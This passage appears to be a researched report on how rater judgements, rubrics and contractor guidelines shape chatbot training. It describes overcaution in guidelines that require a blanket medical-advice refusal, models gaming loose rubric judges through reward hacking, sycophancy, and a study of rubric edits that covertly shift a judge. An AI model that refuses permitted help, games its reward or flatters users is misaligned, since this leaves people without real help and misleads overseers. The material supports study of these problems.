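Random error cancels out more fully as the number of judgements grows. If raters as a whole are split 50:50 on a pair of replies, the share preferring one reply will typically be off by about 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 judgements, and by about half a point in a sample of 10,000. Carelessness also does little harm. If a fifth of the raters in the first pool were so rushed that they chose at random, the vote for caution would fall from 62% to just under 60%, and at β = 0.1 the trained model would still give the cautious reply 98% of the time.

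*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines how raters' distress at upsetting material could bias a model towards comforting replies. In one illustration with invented numbers, a fifth of all judgements come from distressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the more comforting reply. This raises the whole pool's preference for that reply by 0.2 × 0.15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%. Buying more data from the same kind of pool would only make the estimate of 53% more precise. The reward gap is ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12, which multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/β). At β = 0.1 that is a factor of 3.3, so a model that was equally likely to give either reply would now give the comforting one 77% of the time. Nobody has measured such an effect in working raters, but the same arithmetic applies to a shared preference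 for long answers.

Training can also amplify random error when data is scarce. If only 100 judgements bear on an unusual question and one reply wins 55 of them by chance, training with β = 0.1 turns that 55% into 88%. Reward models reduce the problem by pooling similar questions. The problem is worse when raters share a vendor, a training course and a shift pattern, because their opinions are less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent people.

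It can be good that training exaggerates majorities. If the 38% who rejected the cautious reply had misread it, an assistant that is cautious 99% of the time is better than one that repeats their mistake. Slocum and colleagues make this point about a well-known public dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, much of it probably through error. But the formula treats mistakes and considered disagreement the same way, and a lab can't separate them without knowing something about the raters.

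Some rater error that looks like noise evidently leans one way, unlike the errors of the coin-flipping raters. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who gave inconsistent answers in two public datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had been answering at random around the same average as everyone else, removing them should have changed much less.

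### Rubrics

Rubric training replaces the raters' vote with a sum. A judge, which is normally another language model, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is

r(y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ),

where each w is a weight and each c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. This version has no negative points. For rubrics with penalties, such as the one for the dizzy father, developers often divide by the positive points alone.

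For example, a user might ask how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take. Answer A states the correct dose, while Answer B only refers the user to a doctor. A contractor writes two criteria, one for stating the correct dose and one for advising the user to see a doctor.

| Weights (dose, referral) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 5 and 7 | 5/12 = 0.417 | 7/12 = 0.583 |

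As with the dizzy father's rubric, the pharmacology is the same under both weightings, and the contractor's opinion alone reverses the ranking.

In training, the assistant writes a batch of replies to the same question (16 in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues), the judge scores them, and the lab makes the better replies more likely. Eventually a batch will contain an answer that states the dose and also refers the user to a doctor. It scores 1.0 under either weighting, so training makes answers like it more likely. The assistant therefore learns to try to meet every listed criterion in every answer, and the weights matter most when it can't meet them all. Even if a physician gives "refers the user to a doctor" a weight of only 1, training still rewards the assistant for including the referral each time.

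Some designs do not use the contractor's numbers. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving a judge model the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. The judge model then determines how much a missing warning lowers the score. In the version that adds up points, the researchers themselves set the values at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. In both versions, the contractor chooses the criteria and roughly ranks their importance, but the judge model or the researchers determine how much each criterion counts.

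### What rubric training has done in experiments

The method of Gunjal and colleagues achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, over a judge that scores replies without a rubric. Language models wrote most of the rubrics, working from reference answers. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, rubrics written this way led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from rubrics written by physicians. The score was only 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without a reference answer. An expert's judgement can evidently reach the assistant through a reference answer she wrote, even if she never writes a rubric criterion.

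The same model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the rewards and scored the tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. *Autorubric* (2026) found a hint of this in a separate experiment, where the gain was 0.039 under the training judge but 0.023 under another. The second judge scored a fresh set of replies, so chance could account for part of the difference.

A few commercial developers have described how they use rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports on two models. DeepSeek-V4's developers used rubrics for tasks that are hard to check, and GLM-5's developers set criteria for expressiveness and creativity in conversation.

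The most thorough study of what goes wrong comes from Scale AI, a vendor with little to gain from bad news about rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then checked the judge's verdicts against those of three leading models. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the model in training had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of that credit that all three leading models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

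The undeserved credit came from a few recurring kinds of loose marking. The judge accepted one thing when a criterion asked for two, inferred a required statement from context when the reply never made it, or gave credit to a reply that was on the right topic but didn't make the precise claim. Such a judge might tick "lists the signs that call for emergency care" for a reply that told the dizzy father's family only to seek help if things got worse.

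Better marking did not solve the problem. Leading models compared replies from before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's reply on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies gained about one point for completeness but lost almost three for concision, and they also became less accurate.

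Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is the make-up of the rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. An expert can list what a good answer should contain far more easily than all the ways an answer can be rambling or misleading. Machines generated these rubrics, so those written by contractors may be better balanced. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are still lopsided, with 76% of their weight on presence. The study used one training run per setting and relied entirely on models to judge quality, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

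*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that adding up points also lets a reply make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting an easy one. Under the rubric for the dizzy father, a reply that lists the emergency signs and explains the fall in blood pressure, but never says to phone anybody, gets 10 of the 18 points, while a reply that says only to phone the prescriber today gets 8.

The drift penalty does little to prevent this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty values from 0.001 to 0.1 with a weak judge, and the models exploited the judge at every setting. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, so that the assistant has a less fixed target to exploit.

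Small changes in a rubric's wording can also affect scores, though most of the evidence comes from tests of judges rather than of the models they train. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared scores under three versions of a rubric with the same meaning: the original, a paraphrase and one with the criteria in reverse order. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text. Judges can also miss changes in meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria in 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which should have flipped every verdict, but only 16.8% flipped for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but the result suggests that judges often apply their own standard of a good answer and give limited weight to what the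 contractor wrote.

If so, the choice of judge should affect the trained model, but the evidence is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same model with the same rubrics under five judges, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. *QUBRIC* (2026) swapped in a smaller judge and found the trained model's quality essentially unchanged. *QUBRIC* also rewrote its questions so that the rubrics could check the answers more reliably, which may explain the difference, since clearer criteria leave less room for the judge's own taste.

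### When narrow data changes behaviour elsewhere

No lab can buy a judgement on every question, but a reward model can score any text. If its raters saw only medical replies, it will still score a reply about tax or grief, based on whatever features separated preferred replies from rejected ones in its data. Some of those features, such as a correct dose, are irrelevant to tax. But if the preferred medical replies were also longer, more hedged and quicker to recommend a professional, the reward model may favour those habits in every subject, because nothing in its data separated them from good medicine. Training the assistant can spread the habits further. The same parameters produce all its answers, so an adjustment that makes hedging more likely in medicine can also make it more likely in law.

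A lab can limit the spread by including comparisons from other subjects in which the hedged reply loses. The effect of training also depends on the starting model. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the change in a behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model already shows it. Under light training and with the same difference in reward, a habit the model shows half the time will change about 25 times as much as one it shows 99% of the time. A model fresh from pretraining often has no consistent tone or level of caution, so these are among the easiest behaviours to change.

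There is little direct evidence that behaviour learned from contractors' data spreads to other subjects. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained also became more long-winded on HealthBench, whose rubrics weren't used to train them, but HealthBench still covers medicine. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that rubric edits can pass the usual checks yet shift a judge's preferences on other kinds of question, and that models trained on the judge's verdicts pick up the shift. However, the researchers deliberately searched for edits that would do this.

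A criterion may also be applied in languages its writer did not have in mind. Shan and Shao use the example of "respectfulness", which in Japanese and Korean depends on forms of speech that vary with the relationship between the speakers. They also cite a study in which the same model judge's verdicts in different languages agreed only weakly, at about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A contractor in Texas who awards four points for a respectful tone is probably picturing an English reply, and will never see how the judge scores Korean ones.

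## Who writes the guidelines that contractors follow?

A contractor who awards four points for a respectful tone may be following her own taste or her guidelines, the instructions that tell contractors what counts as a good or bad response. One contractor's taste has little effect among thousands of others, but an instruction influences everyone on the project in the same direction.

Even a weak instruction can have a large effect. Suppose raters are evenly split on whether the reply to the dizzy father's family should end with general advice on looking after elderly parents. The vendor then adds a line asking raters to mark down lecturing, and one rater in ten switches to preferring the reply without the advice, which now wins 60% of comparisons. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with two pools of raters (and β = 0.1), the trained model would choose that reply 98% of the time.

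Labs and vendors keep their guidelines confidential, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and from files that vendors forgot to lock. Apart from xAI's instructions to its in-house tutors, these are the main examples:

| Guidelines | Who wrote them | Did the lab know? |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI's safety guidance | Surge | Unclear, because no lab has been linked to it |
| Surge's list of websites for work on Claude | Surge, according to Anthropic | Anthropic says it did not |
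| Instructions to flag "preachy" answers | Google and Meta, or their vendors | Probably |
| Meta's content standards | Meta | Yes |
| Project Lily's instruction guides | OpenAI or its vendors | OpenAI knew of the project |

### Surge AI's safety guidance

*Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Blum, 2025), an Inc. magazine report, describes an 83-page Surge document titled "Updated Safety Guidance". Anyone with the link could open it on Google Docs until Inc. contacted Surge. The document, which Surge had last changed in July 2024, covered subjects including medical advice, sexual content, violence and hate speech.

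Under the rule on medicine, a chatbot could never give medical advice and had to respond with a "punt disclaimer", a sentence saying that it couldn't advise and that the user should consult a professional. The dizzy father's family would get only that sentence. On the physician's rubric for the same question, it would score 0 out of 18, because it sets no deadline for contacting the prescriber, lists no emergency signs and explains nothing. A doctor rating replies under this rule would have to prefer the disclaimer even if she considered it useless.

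Elsewhere Surge was loosening its rules. In the introduction, it told raters that most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. It added that raters who marked answers as unsafe but personally thought them fine might well be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". Surge was encouraging raters to trust their instinct that an answer was harmless, but in the introduction it gave no similar encouragement to raters who found the rules too lax.

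Some of the examples depend on small differences in wording. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?", but if asked how people break into office buildings, it can say in general terms that they avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. It can't give instructions for making a 3D gun, but it can describe how guns are manufactured and compare different kinds. A burglar could easily rephrase the question, so the distinction does little to identify bad intentions. It works better as a limit on detail, and thousands of raters could apply it fairly consistently.

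Other examples require more interpretation. Surge wanted chatbots to refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an "agenda", but to write a good joke about gay people on request, provided it was not insulting and put nobody at risk. It reasoned that the user might simply want inoffensive humour. In practice, the rater has to decide which jokes are insulting. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who studies digital labour, told Blum that there is a "murky, gray zone" in what chatbots may say, and that raters have to work out whether a user is curious or dangerous. Futurism points out that the ban on encouraging illegal acts is also open to interpretation, since laws differ between countries.

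Le Bonniec also criticises a rule about claims that AI will take over the world. Surge told raters that such claims were not dangerous content and that they should mark them as unrelated to safety. Le Bonniec sees this as a sign that a "techno-solutionist" outlook is built into the model, but one labelling rule is weak evidence for that. A category for dangerous content is meant for things like threats and weapon instructions, and a prediction of an AI takeover is neither. Even a rater who takes the risk very seriously could still mark the claim as unrelated to safety.

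A Surge spokesperson told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". That is hard to reconcile with the document, which Surge had revised only a year earlier. It was also written for workers deciding what a chatbot may say, and includes changes to the rules they follow. The spokesperson's reply could still be partly true if Surge started the document much earlier and used the ratings to study its own methods. Blum lists Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients but doesn't link the guidance to either, so it is unclear whether a lab asked for these rules or whether any lab's chatbot learned them.

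### The websites contractors could use

Later that month, Charles Rollet reported in Business Insider on a spreadsheet from Surge's work for Anthropic. It listed more than 120 websites that contractors could use while working on Anthropic's model Claude, and 50 they had to avoid. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, an excerpt from the report, names Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine* among the approved sources. The barred sites included *The New York Times* and Reddit. According to other project documents, the work was meant to make the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately.

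Copyright is a plausible reason for barring the *Times*, which had already sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. But it doesn't explain why other sites were approved, since many of them also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the investment-research firm Morningstar were all approved, and all three told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for training.

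Such a list affects what contractors put in their answers. A physician writing about the dizzy father could take her list of warning signs from the Mayo Clinic, but she couldn't use a Reddit thread in which other families describe living with the same side effect. Her answer would lean towards the outlook of hospitals and universities. That is probably good for a question about blood-pressure tablets, but more doubtful for one about whether to move an ageing parent into the spare room, where other families' experience may be the best evidence.

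Anthropic said its vendor had made the spreadsheet "without our involvement". It also said it had not known of the document until that day and could not validate its contents. Surge declined to comment on this point. Anthropic had reason to distance itself from a list of sites whose owners had not agreed to anything, but no public evidence contradicts its account.

If the account is accurate, the two companies divided the decisions between them. The stated goal of the work was to make the model more "helpful, honest, and harmless", which is Anthropic's phrase for what it wants from its models. Surge decided which publications its contractors could rely on. Anthropic could have read every finished answer without noticing that a particular newspaper was missing from all of them.

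### "Preachy" answers and Meta's standards

Some guidelines seem to start with a lab's dissatisfaction with its own chatbot. Raters on projects for Google and Meta had to flag "preachy" answers. Both companies would have had good reason to want this, since users dislike a chatbot that moralises, and vendors working for two competing labs are unlikely to have come up with the same complaint on their own.

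The word still leaves much to raters' judgment. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a hangover before a presentation, and the reply ends by suggesting that he drink less the night before the next one. One rater will consider this useful advice and another will consider it preaching. A contractor who had learned under Surge's guidance to refer every medical question to a professional might move to a new project where the same referral counted as preaching.

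If raters can flag preaching but not a missing warning, a model can avoid every flag by dropping all warnings, including the one about chest pain that the dizzy father's family needs. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had the opposite problem and made models ramble. A lab can avoid both problems by having raters check for both unnecessary and missing content in the same task.

Meta's own rules were far more detailed. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour when building and training its products, according to a Reuters passage quoted in Willison (2025), *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. Reuters found that the rules had let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with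 children and offer false medical information.

If guidelines classify a sensual reply to a child as acceptable, a rater can still prefer a better reply, but she has no grounds for marking the sensual one as a violation. Unless her task also includes choosing which reply she prefers, the data won't show her objection.

Surge told raters to reject even sound medical advice, while Meta's rules allowed some false medical information. The raters' medical knowledge cannot explain this difference, because both rules applied regardless of what the raters knew.

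Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the contents grim. But he also argued that documents like this are some of the best available descriptions of how chatbots should behave, and he wanted labs to be more open about such decisions. Some labs publish behaviour specifications, which provide some of that openness.

### One Project Lily task, step by step

The fullest account of guidelines in use is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology site 404 Media about a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The report draws on instruction guides, Slack channels, real users' prompts and the project's rating system. The contractors' work has three stages, and the question about the dizzy father shows what each might involve.

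The rater opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees what the user wrote, which can be a whole conversation, but not a username. Above the prompt there is sometimes a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include where they live. For the prompt about the dizzy father, it might mention that the user lives four hours away from him, which makes a fall more worrying. OpenAI runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, but acknowledges that the model makes mistakes. If the rater finds personal information or a potential safety concern, she has to escalate the task.

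**Summarising the intent.** She then writes down what she believes the user is asking ChatGPT to do. She could write "wants to know whether his father should stop taking the tablet", or "is afraid his father will fall and wants to know how urgent this is". Both are fair readings, but her choice affects which replies seem complete. A reply that says to keep taking the tablet and phone the prescriber is enough under the first reading, but under the second it also needs to list the signs that call for an ambulance.

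**Rating the replies.** Finally, she rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises Cox's reporting, raters check whether the response answers the prompt and watch for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. ChatGPT also must not pass itself off as a person. It may write "I found some information", but it may not write "I know what that's like" or talk about what it likes to do "as a chef".

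Suppose the rater has four replies in front of her:

| Reply | Manner | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the user what a devoted son he is | Phone the prescriber today |
| 2 | "I know how frightening it is to watch a parent get older" | Phone today, with a list of emergency signs |
| 3 | Plain | Phone the prescriber today |
| 4 | Plain | Mention it at the next appointment |

She has to mark down reply 1 for sycophancy and reply 2 for claiming a human experience. The choice between replies 3 and 4 is harder, because Lily's raters don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Reply 4 contains no false statements, and a rater without medical training might see nothing wrong with it. It could therefore beat reply 2, which has the best medical advice of the four. Tech Times UK infers that other teams check accuracy. If so, the effect on ChatGPT depends on how OpenAI combines their scores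 with Lily's, which the company hasn't made public.

One instruction guide calls for accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Warmth is difficult to reconcile with the ban on human-like self-description. "That sounds frightening" is probably safe, but "I'm so sorry you're going through this" expresses a feeling that ChatGPT may not have, and two careful raters could disagree about whether it is allowed. One reviewer said that the rules keep changing and often conflict, but also described the work as "very rote", which suggests that most tasks are easy and the conflicts arise in the rest.

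OpenAI knew about the project, since it explained to Cox how it prepares conversations for the contractors. It also had a strong reason to want less sycophancy, because several lawsuits claim that flattery by its GPT-4o model contributed to users' suicides. The project's aims therefore almost certainly came from OpenAI, though a vendor may have written some of the detailed rules.

Some contractors on OpenAI's projects also review other contractors' work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes separate instructions for these reviewers, which include a ban on using AI to do the reviews. Cox interviewed three people about these projects, two of whom worked for Mercor, while the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. A rater whose work reviewers keep sending back will learn the reviewers' interpretation of "appropriately warm",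 even if OpenAI meant something different.

### Does the client, the vendor or the worker decide?

Milagros Miceli and colleagues studied companies that label images for machine learning. They found that clients choose the labels before workers see any data, and that a worker who thinks a label is wrong can do little about it. Over time, people come to treat the labels as a technical matter, even though somebody chose them for a reason. If chatbot data works the same way, raters' own views hardly enter the data, so whether a lab's raters are doctors or students, religious or secular, should matter less than one might expect.

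The rival view is that guidelines are too vague to determine much of what raters decide. Raters have to rely on their own sense of what "preachy", "condescending" or "insulting" means, and a lab can't supervise thousands of such decisions a day. That leaves the real choices to the raters and to the vendor's managers, who answer the raters' questions and decide who stays on the project.

Meta's standards closely fit the findings of Miceli and colleagues. Meta, the client, wrote more than 200 pages on what was acceptable, and contractors had to follow them. Surge's website list doesn't fit, at least if Anthropic's account is true, because Surge, rather than its client, imposed the list. But this doesn't support the rival view either, since a contractor who wanted to use *The New York Times* had no more say than if the client had imposed the list.

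Parts of Surge's safety guidance support each view. Raters have no discretion over the ban on medical advice, but the rule about jokes leaves almost everything to their judgment. In Project Lily, someone above the raters chose sycophancy and human-like language as the faults to look for, but a rater still has to choose which rule to follow when two conflict. Cox reports that contractors on OpenAI's projects ask one another for advice on Slack, such as whether a piece of work looks AI-generated. They probably settle awkward rating questions the same way, and their answers could become rules that OpenAI never wrote or saw.

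This freedom is less useful to a rater who can lose her place without explanation. If she is unsure whether "I'm so sorry" breaks the rules, she has good reason to choose whatever her reviewer would choose. The vendor therefore ends up making many decisions that vague guidelines appear to leave to workers.

Both views also need to account for the effects of training. A vague instruction can control the result almost as firmly as a strict one if it pushes most raters the same way. The word "preachy" probably does this. Raters will disagree about individual answers, but hardly any will read the word as a request for more warnings. If it produces even a modest majority for answers with fewer warnings, training can turn that majority into a strong tendency in the model. Whoever chose the word has then largely determined the outcome, even though the raters made every individual decision.

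Raters' own values matter most when a guideline's wording leaves them almost evenly split. The phrase "appropriately warm" may do this, because it doesn't indicate whether replies are currently too warm or too cold. The result then depends on whom the vendor recruits. No lab has published ratings of the same replies under two versions of its guidelines. Such a comparison would show which instructions change the ratings and which leave the decision to the raters' own values.

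The documents that have become public also cover little of the work in which contractors probably have the most freedom. They deal with safety, sources and tone, and mostly concern people who judge replies or follow fixed rules. A physician who writes a rubric chooses the criteria and often the weights. No rule made public so far specifies, for example, how many points a reply should lose for recommending an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. Image labellers, whose work informed the findings of Miceli and colleagues, rarely have as much control as these physicians. Clients and vendors therefore probably decide most of what a model learns about refusals and tone, while experts have more influence over what it learns about good professional work.

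## What happens to the data when raters or experts disagree?

Experts who are free to choose their own criteria sometimes choose different ones, and raters who follow the same guidelines still reach different verdicts. Labs often collect several judgements of the same reply, and they usually resolve conflicts by aggregation, which combines the judgements into one label, for example by majority vote. Whether this improves the data depends on why the raters disagreed.

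### Why raters disagree

Suppose two physicians rate the reply that tells the dizzy father's family to mention the dizziness at his next appointment, and only one approves. One may have made a mistake, such as overlooking that the father started the tablet only last week. The task may be unclear because nobody told them whether the reader is a relative or a nurse. One may have no settled opinion and answer differently tomorrow. Or they may agree on everything in the case but differ because one cares more about preventing a fall and the other about sparing the family needless alarm.

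When raters disagree because one of them made a mistake, a lab should use the majority's answer. If the task was unclear, the lab should rewrite it, and if a rater would reverse an opinion next week, the lab should give that opinion little weight. But if physicians disagree because their values differ, using the majority's answer means siding with the majority's values.

Unclear tasks seem to be common. In a review cited by *Thomson* (2026), a model developer's technical report, 77% of the guidelines that language researchers give to evaluators had at least one flaw, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales or missing instructions for unusual cases. Vendors' guidelines may be better or worse.

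Unstable opinions show up readily when the same person rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in a public dataset where a rater gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers attributed 57% of the cases to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, or answers from people who have no opinion, and another 32% to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers examined only ratings that contradicted each other, so this doesn't show that genuine preferences are rare.

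The wording of a request also affects its rating. In a second dataset, one rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harmfulness score of 100, and gave a paraphrase of it a 0. Among pairs of requests with the same meaning, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Giving raters the same item more than once won't reveal that they interpret the task differently if each interprets it consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will repeat their own earlier answer. Their disagreement will look like a difference in values, although a clearer definition might remove it.

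### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but it can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 replies. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and they split on the other 20, each accepting ten that the other rejects. They agree 80% of the time. But each accepts 80 replies, and two people who accepted 80% of replies at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them.

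Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters have closed:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the physicians had each accepted only half of the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. A percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often the raters accept replies.

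Researchers use two similar statistics for larger groups of raters and for graded scores. Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error.

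None of these statistics shows why raters disagreed. A kappa of 0.375 could come from two careless physicians or from two careful ones with different attitudes to risk.

### What a vote does to a minority

Suppose 20% of raters hold a certain view and a vendor assigns three raters at random to each item. The view wins a majority vote when at least two of the three hold it, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. Some labs go further and keep only the items on which everyone agrees. All three raters hold the minority view on 0.8% of items and reject it on 51.2%, so it makes up 0.8/52 = 1.5% of the remaining labels.

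| Rule | Minority's share of labels | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 20% | 100% |
| Majority of three raters | 10.4% | 100% |
| Majority of five raters | 5.8% | 100% |
| Unanimous items only, three raters | 1.5% | 52% |

When 20% of raters disagree with the rest, paying for more raters makes the minority's view less likely to decide the label. That is a reason to use voting if the minority is mistaken. A vote of three then roughly halves the error rate, and a unanimity rule almost eliminates it.

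Even if every rating is kept, the minority view may not survive in the finished model. Under the Bradley–Terry model and a typical drift penalty (β = 0.1), training turns an 80:20 split into odds of about a million to one. The way ratings are combined matters most when later training preserves proportions, or when ratings also record how strongly people feel. If two raters find a reply slightly irritating and a third finds it appalling, an average reflects the third rater's stronger reaction, which a majority vote would discard.

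A vote can also hide how much people agree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether replies to 107 prompts about local life were acceptable. Three of them rated each prompt's three replies. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies won majority approval, so keeping only one winner would have discarded a reply that most of the raters accepted. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak included.

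The 79% reflects how lenient the participants were, so it can't show that the approved replies represent different cultural outlooks. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different outlooks. Still, the study exposes a weakness of preference comparisons. A rater who finds both replies acceptable usually has to pick one anyway, and two such raters who pick differently will appear to disagree.

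### Does it matter who the raters are?

Before chatbots became popular, researchers at Google and its Jigsaw unit tested whether raters' identities affect what they judge to be toxic. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave 25,500 news comments to three pools of American raters. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool.

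The pools differed by small but statistically significant amounts. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and its odds of calling one a threat were 29% lower than the African American pool's. But it was slightly more likely than the African American pool to call a comment an insult. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity score differed from that of one of the other pools by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of the comments to which the pools gave the same average score.

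Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on different groups' ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and many of the replies were offensive because they came from an open model without safety filters.

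People who rated the same reply gave different scores 85% of the time, though this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Some of the differences were between groups. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in odds, not distances on the scale.

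The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

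These results may seem backwards, since conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original replies. A likely explanation is that training changes replies less when raters are already satisfied with them. Training also affected only the quality that people had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness. This is some evidence against the worry that training on narrow data changes behaviour elsewhere, although the researchers tested only two qualities.

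In a separate experiment they took everyone's toxicity ratings and varied only the treatment of conflicts:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The gap was 8.4 percentage points, more than twice the gap between training on women's ratings and on men's. Some of the advantage may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different replies, and a unanimity rule discards most of those replies. But averaging also leaves one label per reply, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting therefore probably lost something besides the extra data,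 most likely how strongly raters objected. Similarly, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on yes-or-no versions of the same ratings.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that minority views survived training. It used GPT-4o-mini to score every model by a single standard of toxicity. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But if men and women differ over what is toxic, a lower score only means that a model moved closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard. If a minority wanted blunter replies, a model that gave them would have been scored as a failure. The sample also had too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities, and its members weren't the kind of professionals that vendors now recruit.

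If groups differ, a lab might hope to predict a person's judgement from their background. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three datasets in which many people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. Language models predicted the judgements with and without a profile of the rater.

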